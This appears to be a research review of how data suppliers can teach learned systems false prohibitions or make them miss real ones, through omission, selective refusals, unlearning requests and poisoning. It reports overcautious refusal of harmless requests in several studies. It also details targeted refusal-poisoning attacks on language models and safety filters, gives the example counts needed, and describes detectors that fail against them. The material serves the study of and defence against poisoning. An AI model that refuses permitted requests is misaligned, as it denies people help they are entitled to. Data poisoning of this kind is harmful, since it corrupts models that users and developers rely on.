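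Suppose the supplier provides 99 corridor trips and an honest courier provides one dock trip. Without the term that favours high scores, training would make the predicted ratio of dock trips to corridor trips match the recorded ratio of 1 to 99. The unrestricted model predicts about 2.7 dock trips for every corridor trip, so the network would have to give the dock a score of about 0.004, which is effectively a ban. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the same honest trip would have prevented the ban.

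If half the trips came from the supplier and half from honest couriers who chose among the routes in the normal way, the dock's score would be about 0.21. If only a tenth came from the supplier, the score would be about 0.70, and the pressure towards high scores might cancel the effect. These figures also assume that the network can score each route separately, but a real network would carry some of the effect over to similar places. Still, the supplier no longer has to provide all the relevant demonstrations for the attack to work, and the attack gets stronger as the supplier's share grows.

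There is some experimental evidence that methods of this kind can infer a rule despite examples that contradict it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests what happens when random actions are added so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trips include steps that break the real rule. All the methods got worse as violations increased. The one based on Anwar and colleagues' work was the most robust, though its performance dropped sharply at 80%. This robustness helps a developer whose demonstrators are sometimes careless. It also suggests, without proving it, that a method could learn a false rule despite a fair number of honest trips that contradict it.

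Other methods learn soft constraints, which limit how much of something is acceptable on average instead of banning it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method. One honest trip through the dock shows that the dock is not forbidden outright, but it is consistent with a soft constraint that couriers should seldom go there. A supplier may be satisfied with a robot that hardly ever uses the dock.

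### Methods that estimate uncertainty or use rankings

A Bayesian method estimates how plausible many possible rules are instead of choosing one set of rules. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces one that gives every action in every situation a range of plausible scores. The robot must then satisfy every constraint the software samples from those ranges. In a test with a simulated running robot, the violation rate was 0%, compared with 40% for the method based on Anwar and colleagues' work.

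Such caution might make a false prohibition easier to cause. A supplier might only need to leave the software unsure whether the dock is closed, because the robot would then avoid it to be safe. The benchmark didn't test this, and its results are mixed. In another simulated task, the cautious method still broke the rule 59% of the time.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a method in which a person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and can also specify how far apart the groups are. The software then estimates which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. In one test, the true penalties were 10 for entering one area and 100 for entering another, and the groups included trips through both.

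The absence of dock trips would be weaker evidence here, because the software learns mainly from the rankings. A supplier could put dock trips in a bad group and choose how serious the supposed offence is. That would leave a record, and the hospital could check it by asking staff whether those trips were bad. A subtler supplier could include only dock trips that went badly for some other reason, such as a dropped parcel. Every ranking would then be fair, but the software might still attribute the low rankings to the dock if it had no information about the parcel.

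### Methods that compare alternatives

The software in Peng and Billard's *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats everything a demonstrator did as allowed. It then generates paths that score higher than the demonstrations, on the assumption that such paths must break a rule somewhere, and measures how far each point on them lies from the nearest demonstrated points. It labels points beyond a threshold distance as forbidden and trains a classifier on the labeled points. Peng and Billard note that if the threshold is zero, the software will forbid nearly every place the demonstrators did not visit.

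An honest trip through the dock would count as proof that the dock is allowed, and would make the software somewhat less likely to treat the nearby floor as forbidden. But the software keeps a generated path only if it earns clearly more than the demonstration from the same starting point, and a supplier could exploit this by deliberately recording slow trips. More generated paths would then pass the test, giving the software more supposed examples of cheating to learn from. In Scobee and Sastry's method, slow demonstrations did not affect the gain.

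Zhang and colleagues set out the assumption behind such comparisons in a short proof. If a demonstrator has taken the best path that the rules allow, any path that would have earned more must break a rule. But if a courier deliberately takes the corridor when the dock is open, the software will treat the better route through the dock as a violation, even though it breaks no rule. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the assumption to hold exactly in practice, but they have in mind imperfect demonstrators and an imperfect model of movement, not deceptive demonstrators.

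Two details of their method affect which false prohibitions a supplier could create. The software generates alternatives by slightly changing short stretches of the recorded behaviour, so a false prohibition would probably have to lie near a recorded path. If the recordings came only from the far side of the building, the software might never generate an alternative that enters the dock. The training also raises the average constraint score along a supposedly illegal stretch, because the software can't identify which step broke the rule. A false ban might therefore cover the approach to the dock as well as the dock. The method was fairly accurate with honest demonstrations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the real forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for the best competing method.

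Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe software that balances caution against the chance of a high reward, even if a rewarding path may include unsafe steps. A false prohibition on a high-reward route might be harder to plant, because the reward would still give the robot a reason to take that route. For the same reason, the robot might sometimes ignore a real prohibition.

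The next table applies five of the methods to the hospital example. The entries are predictions based on how each method works, and no experiment has tested them.

| Method | What one honest dock trip does | What the supplier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Rules out a ban on the dock | Control of every trip that might have used the dock |
| Peng and Billard | Marks the dock and some of the floor around it as allowed | Control of every trip that passes close to the dock |
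| Anwar and colleagues | Raises the dock's score, perhaps only slightly | A large share of the relevant trips |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | Helps if somebody ranks the trip as good | Influence over the rankings, or dock trips that went badly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adds a penalty in training for banning the dock | Detours that pass near the dock |

### Letting the learner choose the trips

Suppliers have so much influence partly because they usually decide which situations to record. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that existing methods implicitly assume people produce demonstrations without regard to what the software needs to learn. The paper treats this as a problem of uninformative data and doesn't discuss bad faith. Its solution is to let the software choose the start and goal of the next demonstration, so that it covers places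 where the learned constraints are least certain.

Requesting specific trips would make it harder for a vendor to mislead the software by choosing which trips to show. A vendor who had left out every trip between the pharmacy and the outpatient building might be asked for one. But the vendor would still decide who makes the trip and how, and could send a courier along the corridor, avoiding the dock. The request would help only if an honest demonstrator answered it or somebody checked whether the courier had a reason to avoid the dock.

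### The missing experiment

The closest published work, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), uses constraint inference as a tool for attackers. The attacker has 20 ordinary recordings of a robot controller and a simulator for the same task. The attacker's software uses these to learn which states the controller avoids, then looks for small changes to the controller's sensor readings that will push the robot towards those states. The attack takes place while the robot is running and does not change its training data, so it provides no evidence about false prohibitions. It does suggest that a fairly small set of recordings can be enough to estimate a constraint that an attacker can use.

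Researchers could test this directly with a small addition to an existing benchmark. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* already generates demonstrations with simulated experts, checks each trip against the real rule and normally keeps only the trips that obey it. Researchers could add a second filter that also removes trips through some permitted area, then measure how often each method forbids that area. They could then restore the missing trips a few at a time to find out how many each method needs before it stops forbidding the area.

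## How can leaving demonstrations out remove a rule that does exist?

Demonstrations provide evidence of a prohibition only when the demonstrator would have gained by breaking it. The couriers' absence from the boiler room did not show that it was forbidden, because they had nothing to gain by going there. A supplier who wants a system to miss a real rule can therefore withhold the demonstrations in which someone gave something up to obey it. Hardly anyone has tested deliberate omission, so the evidence that this would work comes mostly from proofs, calculations and experiments with data that had not been deliberately manipulated.

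### What lawful behaviour can reveal

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proved a limit on what software can learn from people who always obey the rules. Like Peng and Billard's later method, its software generates more efficient trips than the demonstrator's and assumes that each one breaks a rule somewhere, without identifying which point on the trip is forbidden.

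If a robot moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the software can identify with certainty only the forbidden points within Δx of the forbidden area's edge. To identify a point, it needs a more efficient trip on which no other point could be the forbidden one. The robot can't reach a deeper point from outside in one step, so every trip there also touches another forbidden point, which could explain the violation by itself. If an isolation ward is ten metres deep and the robot covers half a metre per step, the software can identify at most the outer half-metre with certainty. If the robot moves continuously, that strip shrinks to the boundary line.

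A closed ring around the ward would still keep the robot out. But the software has to learn the ring piece by piece, and each piece needs a demonstration for which some better trip would have cut through it. If better means shorter, the software learns nothing from a straight walk, because no shorter path exists. In a test with a simulated car, Chou and colleagues found that the software learned less of the bottom of the forbidden area, because most of the demonstrations started and ended in places that made it hard to find better drivable routes through that part. Nobody had chosen those places to hide anything, but a supplier could choose demonstrations for that purpose.

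In one small example, some of the squares in a grid of 25 form a forbidden U-shape, and there are about 33.6 million possible sets of forbidden squares. One demonstration reduces the possibilities to 11,648, a second to 48, a third to 12 and a fourth to 3. The last three differ only over two squares, at least one of which is forbidden. No task can distinguish between them, because no shorter path crosses only one of the two squares. So even an honest supplier can't convey the whole rule, and one who withholds all but the first demonstration leaves thousands of possibilities open.

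Developers can fill some gaps with assumptions. When Chou and colleagues had the software assume that neighbouring squares tend to have the same status, it recovered one U-shaped area exactly. The assumption extends evidence the software already has, so it would not help with a forbidden place that none of the recordings provide evidence about.

### The dock with a real ban

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital now bans couriers from the loading dock because lorries reverse there. If the dock were open, people would use it on 70.5% of trips between the pharmacy and the outpatient building. The couriers obey the ban and go another way, so the gain from adding the rule is 1.22, as before, and the software learns the rule easily.

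On other tasks, such as taking meals from the kitchen to the wards, the dock is out of the way and people would use it only 2% of the time. The gain is −ln(1 − 0.02), or about 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 threshold. The software therefore doesn't learn the ban, and more kitchen trips wouldn't change that because the gain doesn't depend on the number of trips.

The supplier doesn't even have to remove every pharmacy trip. Suppose the software treats each task separately and averages the gains, and let f be the share of the recordings that come from the tempting pharmacy task:

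average gain = 1.22f + 0.02(1 − f)

This falls below 0.1 when f is less than about 6.6%.

| Pharmacy trips among 2,000 recordings | Average gain | Does the software learn the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 130 | 0.098 | No |
| 0 | 0.02 | No |

With 130 pharmacy trips, the software has 130 recordings of couriers avoiding the best route. If the dock were open, the couriers would almost certainly not all avoid that route by accident. Even with this evidence, the software would not learn the ban. If it pooled all the trips into one distribution instead of averaging over tasks, it would lose the ban sooner, at a share of about 11%.

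A supplier whose contract forbids deleting anything could get the same result by padding the data. Adding 1,100 kitchen trips to the set with 200 pharmacy trips would lower the pharmacy share to about 6.5%, just low enough for the inference to miss the ban. A developer can counter padding by running the inference separately for each task, since even ten pharmacy trips would then produce a gain of 1.22. This doesn't help if the supplier has withheld all the pharmacy trips.

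A robot trained on such data might work well for months on kitchen runs. It would become dangerous when the hospital assigned it to the pharmacy route, where going through the dock saves the most time.

### Omission compared with a false example

Adding one recording of a courier walking through the dock is a quicker way to erase the ban under Scobee and Sastry's strict method. But that recording stays in the data, where anyone at the hospital who knows the rule can find it and ask who made the trip. Leaving demonstrations out keeps every remaining one true and lawful, so an inspector who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

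Methods that tolerate occasional violations would probably withstand the single bad trip, but they are unlikely to withstand missing demonstrations. In the method of Anwar and colleagues, for example, the software's own reward-seeking agent would seldom use the dock on kitchen runs, so little would lower the dock's score. A cautious method that treats uncertain places as dangerous might keep the robot out of the dock, but it would also keep it out of many permitted places.

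The closest experiment concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who only leaves out training samples. The attack made the classifier get a chosen case wrong while its overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. This is indirect evidence about prohibitions, because the attack targeted a single case rather than a rule, but it shows that selective omission can cause a chosen error.

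### How many refusals does a language model need?

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned early open language models on 20,000 ordinary examples and varied the number of added safety examples, most of them refusals, from 0 to 2,000. A model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

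An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, added 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary examples. They tried this with four models and three sources of ordinary examples (Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA). The table shows two of the twelve combinations of model and source.

| Refusals added | Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca: harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Mistral-7B with Dolly: harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
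|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 9% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 | 82% | 22% | 87% | 9% |
| 200 | 88% | 25% | 67% | 7% |
| 500 | 91% | 34% | 87% | 7% |

In all twelve combinations, most of the improvement came from the first 100 refusal examples. Cutting the examples from 500 to 100 lowered the share of harmful requests refused by at most 14 percentage points, and in one case didn't lower it at all. A supplier who withheld refusals at random would therefore have to withhold nearly all of them to do serious damage, and a client would probably notice that. Mistral also refused fewer harmful requests with 200 examples than with 100, although nobody had tampered with the data, so a weak result is poor evidence that a supplier withheld refusals.

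### Which refusals are missing

A supplier could do more damage by choosing which refusals to leave out. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned for a task such as mathematics, with some safety examples mixed in to preserve their refusals. They split harmful prompts into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal as its target answer. All three models they tested answered fewer harmful requests after training on the hard prompts than after training on the easy ones.

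A refusal teaches a model little if the model would have refused anyway, much as a detour in the dock example teaches little if nobody wanted to go through. A vendor could deliver every refusal in the contract but choose only requests that the client's model already declines, and a client who only counted the refusals would not notice the problem.

The effect of selection varied a lot between datasets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each example's target answer with the model's own answer, and ranked the examples by how much more the target resembled a refusal in the model's internal activity. They used this ranking to pick safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. When the picks came from the BeaverTails dataset, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 27.9% when the same number of refusals came evenly from all categories of harm. With another dataset,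 Aegis, the figures were 4.3% and 6.0%. A vendor's choice of easy examples might therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the dataset.

A dataset can also teach a rule poorly by leaving out one way of asking, even if it includes every forbidden subject. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on refusals of questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on refusals of instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often.

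Leaving out one subject may not always work, because language models have already learned a lot about harm before fine-tuning. The models that An and colleagues trained with no added refusals still refused 13% to 41% of harmful requests. An and colleagues also tested giving the models refusals without the requests that had prompted them. With 500 of these, Gemma-2-9B trained on Alpaca refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% when the requests were included. Mistral trained on Dolly refused only 39%, compared with 87%. A capable model might therefore fill a gap using what it learned before fine-tuning, especially if the remaining refusals include reasons.

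Leaving demonstrations out is more likely to remove a rule that a model could not guess, such as a bank's policy of never discussing a particular product. Researchers could test this by removing all the refusals on one subject while keeping the total number of refusals the same. None of these experiments did so. Bianchi and colleagues say they do not know whether their models were more harmful in some categories than in others.

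### When the harmless examples are missing

The same experiments show that adding refusals also makes models refuse more harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that further safety examples improve safety less and less while these refusals increase. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an extreme case, a training set made up only of difficult harmful prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But refusals of harmless prompts worded like attacks rose from about 21% to between 74% and 84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to at least 32%.

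A supplier could create a false prohibition by leaving out harmless examples that resemble harmful requests, even if it included plenty of other harmless examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their models became overcautious partly because the training data had too few harmless requests that looked dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this with a method that extracts the cues in harmful training prompts that set off refusals, then generates harmless requests containing the same cues. Training on these requests reduced false refusals, while training on ordinary harmless examples from Alpaca left the models strongly overcautious.

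The wording of the refusals matters as well as their number. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, kept 200 safety examples in a set of 2,000 and added a written reason before each refusal. Llama-2-70B then answered 96% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 64%, and remained about as safe. Kim and Kim, who also held the number of refusals fixed, found that specific reasons helped. When the training answers contained only reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of such questions if the reasons named the requested action and 66% if they referred only to "such a request".

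### Deleting examples after training

A contributor can also withdraw demonstrations after the developer has used them. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data deleted. Developers may respond with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

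*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes the attack most like omission. An ordinary contributor supplies genuine data and later asks the model's owner to unlearn exactly those data, in order to damage the model. The owner can check requests against a table of digital fingerprints of the training data and reject any that contain altered examples, but this request passes because the attacker has altered nothing.

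Other versions rely on false requests. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023), a user hides information about one category in samples from another, then asks for those samples to be deleted, which damages the model's performance on the hidden category. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines what happens when nobody checks that the data in a request were in the training set. A table of fingerprints should stop both kinds of request.

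*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, also describes attackers who prepare during training. They manipulate the training data, then make a deletion request that leaves a model that has in effect learned from the clean data plus the poisoned data. Someone who wanted to remove a prohibition could use similar timing. Suppose several couriers supply honest recordings of detours round the isolation ward, and the hospital tests the robot and confirms that it stays out. If those couriers then have their recordings deleted, the robot could lose the rule after passing its test. The hospital would have to test the robot again after every deletion to detect the loss.

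These studies are about damage to a model's accuracy, not about removing a prohibition. They do show that a deletion request can be harmful even when the person making it has a right to.

### Honest reasons for a gap

Most gaps in training data probably have innocent causes. A hospital may have to delete recordings made near an isolation ward because they show patients. The places with the strictest rules are often where people have the most right to privacy, so deleting recordings to protect that privacy can remove the trips from which the robot would have learned the rule. Couriers may also refuse to be recorded because they object to training their replacement, and they don't have to tell the robot's maker why.

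People may also leave demonstrations out for safety. A set of refusals about dangerous subjects has to include dangerous requests, and some people will not want to publish or sell it. An and colleagues, for example, released their code but withheld the examples they used to check their refusal detector, because these contained unsafe information. Bianchi and colleagues did release their harmful prompts, while acknowledging that people could misuse them.

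A supplier can also have both a legitimate and a selfish reason for the same gap. Suppose the haulage company whose logs train a dispatcher deletes the trips on which drivers stopped early, at those drivers' request, and also benefits from the deletion. An investigator could compare the gap with the stated reason. If the company deleted the early stops but kept other trips by drivers who had made the same request, privacy would not explain the choice. If it deleted everything from those drivers, the data alone could not show whether it also wanted to hide the rule.

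## How little false data makes a language model or safety filter refuse harmless requests?

Adding false examples is cruder than leaving out true ones, but researchers have measured its effects much better. In several experiments, they added harmless requests, paired with refusals or labelled as dangerous, to ordinary training data. A few dozen to a few hundred of these examples were often enough to make a model refuse harmless requests. This is direct evidence that examples can teach a false prohibition, but only indirect evidence about suppliers who select genuine demonstrations, because the experimenters created the false ones.

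### Spam filters

The idea is older than chatbots. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes learns from mail already labelled as spam or good. It scores each word by how often it has appeared in each kind, then combines the scores of the words in a new message to classify it as good, spam or "unsure".

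The attackers could only send email, which the filter's owner always correctly labelled as spam. But the messages were full of words that people use in normal correspondence, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, it misclassified 36% of good mail. At that error rate, according to Nelson and colleagues, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message contained tens of thousands of words. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail.

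A second version, the focused attack, blocks particular messages. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving rival bids, and so sends attack emails that mention the rivals' companies, products and staff. In a test with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

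One of two defences that Nelson and colleagues also tested trains the filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it causes noticeably more mistakes on a set of test mail. This caught every message from the broad attack and discarded no ordinary spam. It could not separate focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because they would make the filter misjudge only a bid that had not yet arrived. Similarly, a developer's test set will reveal a false prohibition only if it covers the forbidden subject.

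The other defence adjusts the scores at which the filter classifies a message as good or spam. With this defence, good mail no longer went into the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail.

### Refusing everything

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attempt to cause false refusals in language models. The experimenters took 52,000 pairs of requests and answers and replaced 1% to 10% of the answers with refusals. Another language model wrote the refusals, so each gave a plausible reason that suited the request. The experimenters then trained models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the altered data.

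The trained models refused questions that were not in the training data, such as which US state is the largest. The refusals were usually worded as an inability to answer, for example for lack of access to current information, so a user could easily have mistaken them for a real limitation.

Poisoning hardly changed scores on standard tests. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.36% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 25.39% for a clean model. But MMLU could not have shown much damage, because its questions have four options and both scores are about what guessing would produce. The poisoned answers were easier to detect. GPT-4 gave a sample of them an average score of 4.4, compared with 8.1 for clean answers, although scores varied widely within both groups. The paper leaves methods for filtering out such answers to future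 work.

### Refusing one subject

People soon notice a model that refuses everything. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) instead made models refuse only requests connected with one group. They targeted men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

The training set of 10,000 examples contained 8,500 ordinary requests with answers, 300 genuine safety examples and 1,200 attack examples. Some attack examples paired harmless requests about the target group with refusals. Others paired the same requests about other groups, such as women, with helpful answers, so that the model would learn to refuse because of the group rather than the question.

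The four models they tested refused between 87.75% and 90.5% of requests on the targeted subjects, and about 2% on others. Their scores for general helpfulness and safety stayed close to those of clean models. Smaller amounts of attack data also worked:

| Model | Attack data, as a share of the training set | Scope of the target | Targeted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12% | Whole subject | 90.5% |
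| Llama2-7B | 2% | Whole subject | 68% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | Whole subject | 72% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.2% | One context within a subject | 73% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.2% | One context within a subject | 76% |

To block a single context, such as the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, a supplier needs false data amounting to only 0.2% of the set, or 20 examples in 10,000. A supplier with such a narrow target therefore needs the least data and is also the least likely to be caught by a general test. For a whole subject, the amount of false data looks less tiny next to the safety data. At 2%, there were 200 attack examples and 300 genuine safety examples.

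Al Mamun and colleagues then built the poisoned models into applications, including ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot that asks for a patient's ethnicity before giving advice. They poisoned a model against South Asian patients and then trained it on 10,000 real doctor-patient exchanges. With 1% of the original data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of medical questions from South Asian patients and very few of the same questions from other patients.

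The second application screened CVs by summarising each one and then judging whether the candidate suited the job. The attack taught the model to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. With 1% poisoning, the screener rejected 27% of suitable Stanford candidates, but only 2% when the same CVs named another university. A false refusal can therefore do harm unseen, because the applicant would receive an ordinary rejection and the employer would see only a poor score.

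### Defences that missed the refusals

Several defences that catch other kinds of poisoning failed against this one. One is a detector that examines the internal numbers of an adapter, a small add-on that developers train instead of changing the whole model. Al Mamun and colleagues retrained the detector on examples of their own attack with different targets. It still classed all ten adapters they tested with this poisoning as harmless, although it caught adapters with other kinds.

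Another detector checks for unusual activity inside the model as it processes a prompt. Its accuracy was 98% to 100% on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, but only 5% to 13% on the false refusals. For the false refusals, it was trained on examples about men and tested on examples about the Democratic Party. This mismatch made the test hard, but a real developer would not know the attacker's target either.

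A third defence discards the training examples that the model predicts worst, on the theory that false examples are harder to learn. Discarding half the data removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would.

The attack also worked in federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and send a central server only the changes to the model. When two of ten participants poisoned their data, the shared model refused 95% of questions about the Democratic Party. Four methods of removing or limiting suspicious contributions lowered the refusal rate only to 91–94%.

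Al Mamun and colleagues suggest checking the refusal examples by hand, because a few hundred are enough to keep a model safe, but they doubt this is practical for large datasets. It might be practical for a hospital buying a few hundred refusal examples from a vendor. A doctor reading them would quickly see that a model should answer a question about ordinary back pain.

### A safety filter with 60 bad examples

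Many companies also run a safety filter, a separate model that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. They may retrain it often, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a system for retraining filters quickly. They trained Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion parameters, on 3,000 jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless queries. In the main attack, at most 60 of these 6,000 examples (1%) were harmless text labelled "unsafe".

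Without poisoning, the filter flagged almost no harmless inputs. When the bad examples were multiple-choice questions, it flagged 100% of harmless questions in that format. The same attack in JSON, a common format for structured data, made it flag 100% of harmless JSON questions, and the plain-text version made it flag 91% of harmless plain-text questions. Questions from a different exam gave similar results, which suggests that the filter had learned to flag the format whatever the content. The effect mostly stayed within the chosen format, although the multiple-choice attack also made the filter flag 22% of plain-text questions.

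The attack worked better on some targeted subjects than on others. The false positive rate was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for school biology. On subjects the attack did not target, the rate averaged 4.7%.

Huang and colleagues also targeted the names of companies' chatbots. According to the paper's main text, the filter flagged 98% of harmless queries mentioning ChatGPT and 19% of those mentioning Claude. In a caption, the figures are 95% for ChatGPT and less than 12% for Claude and Gemini. Either way, people would seldom get an answer if they mentioned ChatGPT but usually would if they mentioned a rival.

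The results for general queries are harder to interpret because the introduction reports false positive rates of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but a later caption gives 39% to 50% across four collections of queries with 5% poisoning. The paper also describes the opposite attack, in which poisoned training data make a filter miss harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model screened incoming material before it could affect the training set. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned items (24.1% for one type of attack) and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Cleaning the flagged items often deleted everything or left traces of the attack.

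The second defence replaced the model that prepares the filter's training examples with one hardened against manipulation. This cut the false positive rate for professional law from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues used fixed attacks, and they warn that an attacker who adapted to the defence might get much further. Both defences are meant to keep outsiders from getting bad examples into the data. They would do little to stop a vendor whom the developer pays to supply examples, because the vendor can supply bad ones directly.

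### Why so few examples are enough

One reason is that honest data seldom contain counterexamples on the targeted subject. SpamBayes shows this with simple arithmetic. If the training set has equal numbers of spam and good messages, the basic score of a word is

score = spam messages containing the word / all messages containing the word

The full method also allows for unequal numbers and moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. Suppose an attacker gets a word into 100 spam messages, and no other spam contains it. The numbers below are invented.

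| Word | Good messages that contain it | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A rival bidder's name | 0 | 1.00 |
| A term from one project | 10 | 0.91 |
| "Meeting" | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The size of the whole training set does not affect these scores. Another million good messages would not help the rival bidder unless some of them contained its name.

Language models and modern filters do not count words in this way, but the experiments fit the same pattern. Al Mamun and colleagues' models had seen answers to the same questions about other groups, and they rarely refused those questions. In *Rapid Poison*, the filter's harmless examples covered general queries well. According to the later figures, the attack was much weaker on general queries than on a single format, even with five times as much bad data. The choice of bad examples also mattered. When Huang and colleagues took the bad examples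 from the same collection as the harmless ones, the chatbot's name was the main difference between the two groups, and the filter flagged 19% of queries about Claude. When the bad examples were harmless queries from elsewhere, it flagged 48%.

In Scobee and Sastry's method, one honest trip through the hospital's loading dock was enough to rule out a ban. A language model weighs its examples against one another, so one honest answer probably would not be enough. The main experiments do not vary the number of honest answers on the targeted subject, so they do not show how many a developer would need.

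The other reason is that the model already knows how to refuse. Training only has to extend an existing behaviour to a new subject. Al Mamun and colleagues express this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between probability distributions that Scobee and Sastry also use. If a model refuses a request with probability p, the smallest change that raises this probability to α has a cost of

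cost = α ln(α / p) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / (1 − p)]

Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats from the model's original behavior. Raising a new kind of answer to 90% from one in a million requires about 12.1 nats, and controlling the details of that answer would require more. Refusals are easier to induce only if the model is already more likely to refuse than to give the new answer, which will usually be true of a model with safety training.

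The researchers tested this by training a model on 100 prompts, either to refuse them or to give unfamiliar answers. Learning to refuse changed the model less than learning the unfamiliar answers. In the federated experiment, participants who were teaching refusals sent updates that were closer to the previous shared model than those from honest participants. This helps explain why defences that look for outliers failed.

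Research on models' internal activity also suggests that refusal is a ready-made behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model towards refusal by adjusting this activity and found that they could separate the reason for a refusal from the topic of the request. Training might therefore lead a model to apply a familiar reason for refusing to a topic that nobody meant it to cover.

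However, models can learn to refuse without earlier training in refusal. Those in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* did, though they had only general pretraining before the experiment. But even the lowest poisoning rate in that paper used 520 bad examples, far more than the 20 that were enough to cause refusals on a narrow subject in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*.

### How far the results carry to frontier models

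In the experiments above on false refusals and safety filters, the attacked models had at most 13 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are generally much larger. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, came closer to testing frontier models by using OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. They trained models on ten harmless requests paired with refusals. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of safe requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3%. With 20 examples and a trigger phrase, the figures were 77.8% and 12.5%.

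This is the best evidence that stronger models may resist the attack, but it compares only two models, both now old. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o's better reasoning protected it. They did not test that explanation, and ten examples may have been too few to change GPT-4o.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of bad examples or a fixed share matters greatly for a frontier developer with millions of training examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They saw the same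 pattern in fine-tuning when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The open model Olmo 3 has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. If false refusals follow the same pattern, a few hundred bad examples might be enough to block a subject. If the share of bad examples matters instead, an attacker aiming for 2% would need 42,000.

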